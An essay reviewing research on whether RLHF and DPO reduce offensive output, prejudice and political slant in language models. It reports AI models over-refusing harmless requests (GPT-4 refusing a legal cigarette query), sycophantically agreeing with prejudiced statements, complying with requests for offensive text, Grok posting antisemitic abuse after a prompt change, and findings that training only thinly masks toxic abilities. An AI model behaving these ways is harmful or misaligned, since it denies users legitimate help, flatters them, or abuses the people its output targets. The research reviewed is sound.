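| Probability before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 31% | 2.2% |

A prompt that strongly invites abuse can therefore still produce it after training, even if raters disliked the abuse just as much as in other contexts. The formula also implies that training can make offensive output more likely. If a user asks for something offensive and raters were told to put helpfulness first, the offensive answer may score higher than a refusal. With a reward 3 above the alternative and β = 1, its probability would rise from 3% to 38%.

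Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and similar algorithms optimize stand-ins for the objective. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. If their model had reached the optimum, a reward gap of only 0.1 would have cut a 3% probability to 0.02%, and the model would almost never have produced output that the reward model scored even slightly lower.

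Training usually stops long before that point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original model. The penalty can still matter, since contractors rated Ouyang and colleagues' models highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2. The formula is therefore a good guide to which answers become rarer, but not to toxicity rates.

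DPO starts from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result depends only on the new model and the old one, so a developer can train the new model directly on the comparisons. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO therefore makes insults rarer if they appear more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones.

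### Deciding what the reward penalizes

Nothing in the mathematics of RLHF refers to offensiveness, so the developer has to put the standard into the data. Ordinary requests supply little such data. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark problems in models' answers to customers' prompts. Apart from a few categories, such as whether an answer suited a customer assistant, the problems were too rare to show significant differences between models. These rare problems included sexual or violent content and denigration of a protected class.

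Developers therefore also collect prompts designed to cause trouble, a practice called red teaming. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers try to draw harmful responses from its models and choose the more harmful response each time, which moved the conversation in a more harmful direction. This let workers trick the model thoroughly, but the researchers believed it also made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to collect conversations in which people mostly chose the better response.

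*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) instructed workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers picked topics within their own tolerance for unpleasant material instead of following a list. This protected them, but their choices also determined what the data covered. A prejudice that nobody thought of, or that nobody wanted to discuss, would barely appear in it.

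Human comparisons can also teach the wrong lesson when the guidelines are vague. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes models that, after RLHF, still gave advice on committing crimes but also refused innocuous requests. OpenAI thought that underspecified instructions to raters could cause both faults. Its remedy was to add rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that classify an answer according to a rubric written by people. One rubric had four categories:

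- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, for example an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing requests known to be safe and answerable. The second reward matters because a model could obey a rule against offensive text by refusing every request.

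OpenAI illustrates the problem with a user who asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 refused, on the grounds that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version said that it could not endorse smoking, then suggested discount tobacco stores and duty-free shops, among other places. Cigarettes are legal for adults, so the first answer had stretched a rule about illegal goods to cover a merely unhealthy one. (OpenAI cautions that the model's answers vary, so the later version might not always respond this way.)

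OpenAI made the rules more detailed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). A language model checks each answer against a set of propositions, such as that the answer contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request, and replies only yes or no to each. Separate rules then rank answers as ideal, less good or unacceptable, depending on whether the policy calls for a firm refusal, a gentler refusal or compliance. A refusal that lectures the user can therefore rank below one that simply declines, whereas a single "harmful or not" score would not distinguish between them.

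A language model can also replace the human rater altogether, which researchers call AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe a version in which people supply only a written rubric and the model produces the comparisons. This is cheaper, and a developer who changes a policy can rewrite the rubric and grade everything again. But any consistent error by the grader affects the whole dataset. If the grader, like the toxicity classifiers, overrated the toxicity of texts that mention gay or transgender people, training would discourage harmless answers about them.

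Current developers still use the same ingredients, as OpenAI's Model Spec and the Rufus-Air recipe show. Training with verifiable rewards also keeps the KL-penalized objective, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* observes that only the source of the reward differs. A reward for passing a program's tests does not discourage slurs, so the preference data, the rules or the supervised examples have to do so.

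### InstructGPT followed instructions, including offensive ones

Ouyang and colleagues tested the toxicity of OpenAI's InstructGPT models on 5,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. They presented each prompt in three ways: by itself, with an instruction to complete it "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, for models with 175 billion parameters. The last row is the finished InstructGPT. They mixed pretraining text into its RLHF step to limit its benchmark losses.

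| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| RLHF | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it scored 16% lower for toxicity on average, and Ouyang and colleagues reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When told to be offensive, it scored 40% higher. Human ratings of 1,729 prompts confirmed the results for no instruction and for the respectful instruction.

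The best explanation is that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, as one would expect from training that prioritized helpfulness. GPT-3's toxicity score barely changed when it was instructed to be respectful, whereas InstructGPT's fell sharply with instructions to be respectful and rose sharply with instructions to be toxic. RLHF considerably worsened one kind of politically incorrect output, compliance with requests for offensive text, but barely changed toxicity when the prompt didn't request it.

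But the test may have missed some improvement, because the researchers generated text at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. If training cut the probability of an insult from 3% to 0.15%, this method would probably show no change, since the insult was never the most probable continuation. Gehman and colleagues' method of drawing 25 continuations per prompt is better at detecting rare events.

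The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning had the lowest toxicity score when given no instruction. Human raters also found it the least toxic, but they rated its continuations the worst fit for the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or degenerate text. A model can get a good toxicity score by writing very little. The fine-tuned model in the table also differed slightly from the one RLHF started from, so the difference between those rows does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

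Ouyang and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and another in which the mechanic is "she". They reported the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit if the model finds both sentences equally likely and approaches zero as it favors one. On these occupation sentences, InstructGPT scored 0.737, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.735. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.696 and GPT-3 0.796, so InstructGPT was more biased by this measure. But entropy captures only how certain a model is, so a model that always made the mechanic a woman would look just as biased as one that always made the mechanic a man.

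### General-purpose preference data

OpenAI's team used its own contractors and its customers' prompts. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), a different team from the one behind the 4chan experiment, instead used Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They fine-tuned four base models with up to 7 billion parameters on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons, then applied either PPO or DPO. Because they tested the models after each stage, they could measure the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately.

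Li and colleagues measured toxicity as the highest score among five continuations of each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning raised it slightly and preference training brought it back down, leaving a net change too small to distinguish from noise. The training data may explain both effects. Of the answers raters had preferred, 5.7% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO respond to the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the preferred answers were toxic only slightly less often.

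The result for stereotypes was much worse. Li and colleagues showed each model 1,152 prejudiced statements about demographic groups and asked whether it agreed. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Some of the preferred answers in the training data were also bad examples. When a user asked whether blonde people are really dumb, the preferred reply began by saying that some stereotypes are "well-founded".

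Moral judgment seemed to improve. The models were given 983 descriptions of wrong actions, such as peeking at another student's exam, and asked whether each was morally wrong. The share they failed to identify as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. This is the one clear benefit the study reports, but it may reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes", which was the right answer to every ethics question and the prejudiced answer to every stereotype question. That tendency would make a model look both more ethical and more prejudiced. The ethics test could not detect it because it included no innocent actions.

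Truthfulness fell by an average of 25% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The models had to repeat the correct answer from a list, and a response that repeated none of the options counted as wrong. Base models gave a usable answer 92 to 100% of the time, but Li and colleagues do not report the rate after training, so part of the loss could come from answers in the wrong format. By contrast, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and OpenAI reports large gains for GPT-4 after RLHF. RLHF therefore does not always reduce truthfulness, and the decline Li and colleagues found may come from the particular data, the small models or the test.

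Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, though they did not test any. Their study is still the most direct evidence that training on general human preferences does not automatically reduce offensive output. The reduction depends on whether the preferred answers are much less offensive than the rejected ones, which may not be the case in a typical preference dataset.

### Larger reductions in later models

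OpenAI reports that GPT-4 gave toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. These improvements are much bigger than InstructGPT's, and they fit the idea that rules aimed at specific faults work better than general preferences. But GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so the comparison does not measure how much RLHF changed GPT-4. The two models also differed in pretraining, and OpenAI disclosed few details of GPT-4's size, data or training method.

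Open models can be compared with their base versions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts was 20.3% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 2.6% for the instruct version. On toxic prompts, the rate was 98.8% for the base model and 62.8% for the instruct version. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 21.7% to 4.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 99.5% to 79.3% on toxic ones. As the formula for the optimum would suggest, post-training reduced toxicity by a larger proportion where offensive text was already fairly unlikely.

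These percentages are probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, as in Gehman and colleagues' work. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but they cannot be, because some exceed the average maximum score for the same prompts.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) measures toxic texts as a share of everything the models wrote and reports smaller differences. Between the base and instruct models, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9.2% to 6.3% for Llama 2 7B. But on one of the six sets of prompts, the rate rose from 4% to 9% for Llama 3.1, and on another it rose from 7% to 15% for Llama 2. Like other comparisons of base and instruct models, these cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

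Instruct models still give toxic answers to harder prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four of them with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, and classified 39.5% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as toxic, and between 34% and 38% of those from the other three. It did not test the base versions. In Meta's ToxiGen test, reported in *Llama 2*, the rate for the base version of Llama 2 7B was only 21.25%. An older base model is unlikely to be less toxic than newer instruct models, so the two tests probably differed in their prompts or scoring, and their percentages should not be compared.

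## What remains inside the model after training

A post-trained model that rarely writes insults may have lost the tendency to write them, or it may still have the tendency but seldom express it. Toxicity scores on ordinary prompts cannot distinguish these cases. In the formula for RLHF's optimum, no probability reaches zero, which suggests that the tendency survives. However, the formula describes only the model's output, not what happens inside it.

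To test whether training removed a model's ability to write insults or only suppressed it, researchers can make a small change to the model or its prompt without giving it new examples of offensive text. If insults return at about their old rate, the ability was only suppressed. If they return only after the model learns from new examples, training had probably removed it. Finding that a model still represents insults internally is weaker evidence of suppression, because the model also needs that representation to recognize abuse. Researchers also use indirect questions, which can reveal a prejudice that no longer appears in direct answers.

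### How DPO makes a model less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 units called neurons, which read and update a long list of numbers representing the text so far. When the list matches a neuron's pattern, the neuron adds its own fixed set of numbers, called a vector, which makes some words more likely and others less.

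To find the neurons involved in toxic text, the researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Trained on online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, it classified 94% of a held-out set correctly. The researchers then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. One of them promoted "garbage", "trash" and several profanities. Subtracting its vector at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

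Next, they applied DPO, using pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one deliberately made toxic. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, yet the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, barely changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic neurons still had their old vectors but were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved the internal state away from the patterns that activate them.

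DPO suppressed the toxicity in GPT-2 without removing it, since Lee and colleagues could reverse the effect. This is stronger evidence than the small changes in weights, which can add up to a large change in behavior. They took the patterns that seven of the toxic neurons respond to and multiplied them by ten, which made those neurons activate more strongly. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had just after DPO.

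In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 and three larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each base model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activity to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, just over half of them contributed less to toxicity, and the rest contributed more.

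When the researchers copied the post-DPO activity of every neuron that had shifted away from toxicity, Llama's score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved. They conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. That prediction is plausible for Llama, but Lee and colleagues' method of turning up seven neurons might not work on it, because so little of DPO's effect depends on the toxic neurons. Both studies trained on pairs designed to contrast toxic with non-toxic text. A full post-training pipeline uses many rounds of training and mixed data, so it could change a model more deeply.

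### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Tam looked for the same pattern in politics by comparing the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam mainly used a linear probe, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, to separate the parties based on the instruct model's internal state. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time. Republican tweets scored 0.080 on average and Democratic tweets scored −0.086.

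Tam then used the probe to score the internal states that the 84 prompts produced. In the base model, the scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. In the instruct model, they ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. A range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

The base model scored highest on the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. It scored lowest on "The ACLU fights for", where it wrote "we" as if it belonged to the civil liberties group. The instruct model described both organizations from the outside and listed their positions.

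Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because the probe was trained on the instruct model. Post-training changes which internal features are active, so a direction that separates the parties in one version may track something else in the other. The scores do seem to match the slant of what the base model wrote, but confirming that they measure partisanship would require a probe trained on the base model. Until then, the safe conclusion is that the base model's internal states vary more from prompt to prompt along this direction than the instruct model's do.

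To investigate the scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 64 out of 32,768). Tam read the tweets that activated the most informative features and identified five features with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. In the base model, these features fired occasionally. The anti-Biden feature, for instance, fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. In the instruct model, all five were zero for all 84 prompts.

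The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature recorded as zero in that result may still have been weakly active. The labels also depend on Tam's reading of the tweets. A feature labeled as social justice advocacy was active on the base model's abortion prompt, but also on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

The probe can pick up style as well as politics. The instruct model's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. About two-thirds of that figure was a constant the autoencoder had absorbed from the congressional tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to numbered lists and formal language, which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets.

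To test whether the features also influence the output, Tam added a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it was writing. The base model called federal diversity programs "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature added and "a moral imperative" with the progressive feature added. The instruct model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

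"Severed" is probably too strong. In earlier work, pushing the instruct model along the probe's whole direction, instead of a single feature, reversed its stance on some prompts and made it invent political authorities, though it sometimes moved the text toward the wrong party. This is the best evidence of suppression, because partisan text came back without any retraining. The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the instruct model can still distinguish Republicans from Democrats, which it has to do to summarize a campaign speech, not that it tends to take sides.

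### Overt and covert prejudice

Researchers can also look for hidden prejudice without examining a model's internals. In 2024, when GPT-4 was still among the leading models, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models without mentioning race in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They showed each model tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and tweets in Standard American English, many of them translations of the first set. They then measured which adjectives the model associated with the writer of each tweet.

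One study compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favorability of the top five adjectives rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only dialect indicated that the speaker was African American, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The models trained with human feedback associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" and speakers of the dialect with words like "lazy".

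Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert prejudice, because it improved the overt associations but did not significantly change the covert ones. In the study's best-known experiment, models judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a single text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. These figures are averages over models with and without human feedback, so they show the prejudice but not the effect of RLHF.

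GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways too. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training models themselves. They trained the Llama 3 8B base model on Anthropic's public comparisons, using DPO and two other preference methods, and then repeated the dialect test. The base model linked both very bad and very good traits with African American English and neutral traits with the standard dialect. None of the methods changed this pattern much, even with three passes through the data or with other preference datasets. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also persisted. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more, though the measurements were noisy.

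This is good evidence that ordinary preference training, at least on a modest scale, leaves covert prejudice largely unchanged. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might have a larger effect. Meta's instruct version of Llama 3 8B, which had much more post-training, came closer to treating favorable and unfavorable traits alike. But it associated nearly every trait with Standard American English, which the researchers consider a new bias.

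The likely reason is that common preference datasets, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Barnhart and colleagues translated about 75,000 of Anthropic's preference comparisons into African American English, with little effect on the overall pattern. The translated data expose a model to the dialect but don't reward equal treatment. If this explanation is right, training did not suppress covert prejudice, because it never acted against it.

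Post-training may strengthen some covert associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or bad traits, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the instruct model 8.1%. In a second test, the models had to pair "black" and "white" with positive and negative words. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative words about half the time, but the base model did so 64.1% of the time and the instruct model 91.4%.

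In the smaller 8B models, Sun and colleagues found that "black" in an ambiguous prompt activated the ideas of race and color about equally in the base version, but mainly color in the instruct version. They suggest that the safety training takes effect only when the model represents race. When they tested this by inserting internal states from a prompt about race into the instruct model, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

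The same finding makes the 91.4% hard to interpret. If the instruct model treats "black" as a color, some of its pairings may come from phrases in which the color stands for something bad, not from racial bias. When the 70B instruct model paired names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. The instruct model's racial bias is therefore probably smaller than the 91.4% suggests.

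More recent work shows that dialect still affects how post-trained models rate text. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had post-trained models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits. The models generally gave the African American English version lower scores for traits such as intelligence and higher scores for traits such as rudeness. Most of the gaps were small or moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and they were usually larger when the models rated both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap grew by about half.

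In contrast to Hofmann and colleagues' results, naming the dialect did not reliably help. It reduced the bias of the Meta and DeepSeek models when they rated tweets one at a time, but increased the bias of the DeepSeek and OpenAI models in side-by-side ratings. Since the study includes no base models, it cannot show how post-training changed the bias. Even when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, the gap shrank for only some traits and grew for others.

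Safety behavior can also depend on whether users state their identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two newer models from Google and Alibaba refused requests more often when users said they were Black than when they only wrote in African American English.

### What the Grok incident shows

Determined users can still get suppressed output from post-trained models. In July 2025, xAI's own instructions were enough to make Grok produce it. Over the July 4 weekend, the company changed Grok's published prompt to permit politically incorrect claims, according to PBS. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

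xAI blamed a different set of instructions. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, an update late on July 7 accidentally brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages that xAI identified through experiments. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging.

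The line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, as Willison also notes. xAI's explanation therefore differs from the familiar one, in which the published permission to be politically incorrect caused the antisemitic posts. That permission may have contributed, but the order of events alone is not enough to establish that it did.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, the company did not need to retrain Grok to get these posts, only to change the text it received. A prompt can draw out only what a model is able to write, so Grok's post-training had not removed the ability to write antisemitic abuse. A test by the New York Times, which The Decoder describes, also shows how much prompts can do. Reporters gave Grok 41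 political questions under system prompts from different dates, and some of its answers changed considerably.

The incident is much weaker evidence about RLHF. There is no base version of Grok to compare, so nobody can tell how much its training had suppressed such output. Grok may also have been following its instructions to offend and to match the tone of hostile posts, as InstructGPT does when told to be offensive. In that case, post-training helped cause the output rather than just failing to suppress what the model learned in pretraining.

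## Whether RLHF gives models a political slant

A political slant is a consistent lean toward one side's positions across many political questions. A model can have one without insulting anyone. Training against offensive text could still create a slant if raters or written rules more often treat one side's views, or criticism of the groups one side defends, as offensive.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Asked to criticize Christianity, the model wrote a ten-point critique that ranged from sexual abuse to colonialism. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered to criticize particular laws and movements instead. Declining to attack either religion would avoid offense, but declining only for Islam favors a side, since Islam is a left-coded topic in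 American politics and Christianity a right-coded one.

One pair of answers can't establish a pattern, and GPT-5.5's training included much more than RLHF. Researchers have to compare models before and after RLHF to find out whether it causes a slant.

### Slant at each stage of training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls. For each question, it compares the probabilities a model gives to the answers with the distribution of a group's answers. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. For example, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67 on that question, and one that always answers "not at all" scores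 0.

The table shows average scores for two pairs of models. In the OpenAI pair, davinci is a base model and text-davinci-003 is a later model trained with RLHF. The other pair comes from AI21 Labs, which also used human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
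| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Davinci's answers matched those of moderates best, and those of liberals and conservatives about equally. Text-davinci-003 matched every group less well, but its score fell less for liberals (0.053) than for the very conservative (0.111), which left liberals as its closest match overall. On religion, its answers were still closest to those of conservatives. The scores fell for every group because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas members of real groups disagree with each other. For example, it gave 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, which exaggerates typical liberal opinion.

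AI21's tuned model stayed closest to moderates and moved only slightly toward liberals, so human feedback does not always produce a shift as large as OpenAI's. However, AI21 disclosed little about its training, and its listed base model may itself have been tuned to follow instructions. The difference may come from who rated the outputs. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the contractors Ouyang and colleagues had hired, who were mostly young and often had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this resemblance is not proof, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models or disclosed who the raters were.

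Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites Rozado's 2024 study of 24 conversational models, among other work, for the view that base models do not necessarily lean left and that the lean appears to enter during post-training. But base models are difficult to test because they often fail to follow the instruction to answer, so a score near the center may reflect inconsistent answers, not moderate ones.

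Rozado also fine-tuned models on politically selected material. Mind Matters (2024) reports that a small amount of data and modest computing power were enough to move a model to a chosen political position. Developers can therefore use post-training to create a slant deliberately, but this does not show that ordinary post-training creates one by accident.

Ceron and colleagues found roughly two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining data. They also found that the data used to post-train OLMo 3 contained less political text, but that this text leaned further left.

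| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The left-leaning share of OLMo's data fell by about 40% from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning, while the right-leaning share fell by more than 80%. Developers who select inoffensive examples may discard more right-leaning text, but nobody has tested this on OLMo's data. The DPO figures are harder to interpret, because a dataset full of left-leaning text would not push a model left if the preferred and rejected answers were equally left-leaning.

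To see how the model changed during training, the researchers asked each OLMo checkpoint to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, wording each statement 72 ways and asking each version 30 times. The base model already favored a larger welfare state and more environmental protection. The post-trained checkpoints leaned the same way on all eight issues, generally more strongly. Post-training therefore seems to have amplified a lean that came from pretraining in this family. Some of the increase may only reflect post-trained models answering such questions more consistently. OLMo 3 is also the only family in the study with data for every stage.

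This doesn't contradict the finding that davinci was closest to American moderates. Ceron and colleagues measured whether models supported or opposed statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favor of free childcare three days a week. Santurkar and colleagues measured how far models' opinions were from those of the American public. A model could support free childcare and still resemble an American moderate overall.

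A slant can also enter through the reward model. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer truthful answers and found that the models leaned left. Hagendorff thinks this is probably because the liberal position on climate or public health is to accept the scientific consensus. That could explain preferences on questions of fact. But a statement such as "taxes on the rich should rise" is neither true nor false, so a reward model that favors it has probably learned something else, such as a style shared by truthful and left-leaning sentences in its data. Either way, RLHF with such a reward model could push a language model left even if no rater expressed a political preference.

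### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff goes further and argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The premise is that alignment is never neutral, because developers have to decide what counts as harmful, helpful or honest. This is hard to dispute, but a value judgment need not be partisan, since a conservative and a progressive can both want a model that doesn't use slurs.

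Hagendorff then links the chosen values to the left. Liberals give most weight to avoiding harm and to fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' alignment guidelines do not explicitly include. The best reply is that a developer could include them, for example by telling a model to respect tradition or by counting disorder and lost free speech among the harms to avoid. Hagendorff writes that conservative values are "simply not considered" in current alignment work, which describes developers' current practice rather than a requirement of alignment.

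To support this link, the paper cites research that associates left-leaning governments with lower inequality, better public health and less militarization, and liberals with openness and reflective thinking. These are correlations, and the choice of outcomes already favors one side, since someone who cared most about economic growth or public order would choose different ones. Even if left-leaning governments did less harm by every measure, an assistant could report the evidence without recommending a party.

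The part of the argument about honesty is more persuasive. People on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, so a truthful model will contradict them more often, and Fulay and colleagues' result is consistent with this. But this applies only to disputes about facts. A model can say that humans are warming the planet and still give the arguments for and against a carbon tax.

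Finally, Hagendorff rejects neutrality as a goal, arguing that real neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. That is true of neutrality about everything, but a model can be neutral between political parties and still refuse to help anyone harass a neighbor. It can help a supporter and an opponent of gun control write equally good letters to a senator.

The premises give good reasons to expect current practice to produce a left lean, but they do not make one inevitable. Hagendorff concedes that much of the research on political bias uses poor methods, especially when it relies on questionnaires, but argues that so many studies with the same result must still be convincing. Their number adds little evidence, however, if they share a flaw.

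### Forced choices and open questions

Critics object that many tests force a choice. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight post-trained models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and let them only agree or disagree with each statement. All eight leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. Their economic scores ranged from −0.567 to −0.917, where −1 is the far left and 1 the far right. The results also depended on language. Gemini 2.0 Flash's economic score moved 0.242 to the right when it took the test in French.

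Tam suggests that the lean in such studies may come from the question format. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot say that there are arguments on both sides. Its forced answers may happen to match liberal positions on one set of questions without reflecting a wider preference. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B responded to all of Tam's open-ended prompts with neutral text.

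This explanation fits Llama but not some other results. Santurkar and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same multiple-choice questions, so the format alone cannot explain the change between davinci and text-davinci-003. If forced answers were arbitrary, some of the eight models should also have leaned right. A forced choice therefore seems to reveal a real default, though it may rarely matter when a model is free to qualify its answer.

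Open-ended tests can miss a slant, because a text that lists both sides can still favor one through its order, emphasis or caveats. Phan and colleagues call this covert bias and identify 38 techniques that produce it, such as demanding more evidence from one side. A reader would notice the slant in GPT-5.5's critique of Christianity only by comparing it with the model's reply about Islam.

### Four audits from 2026

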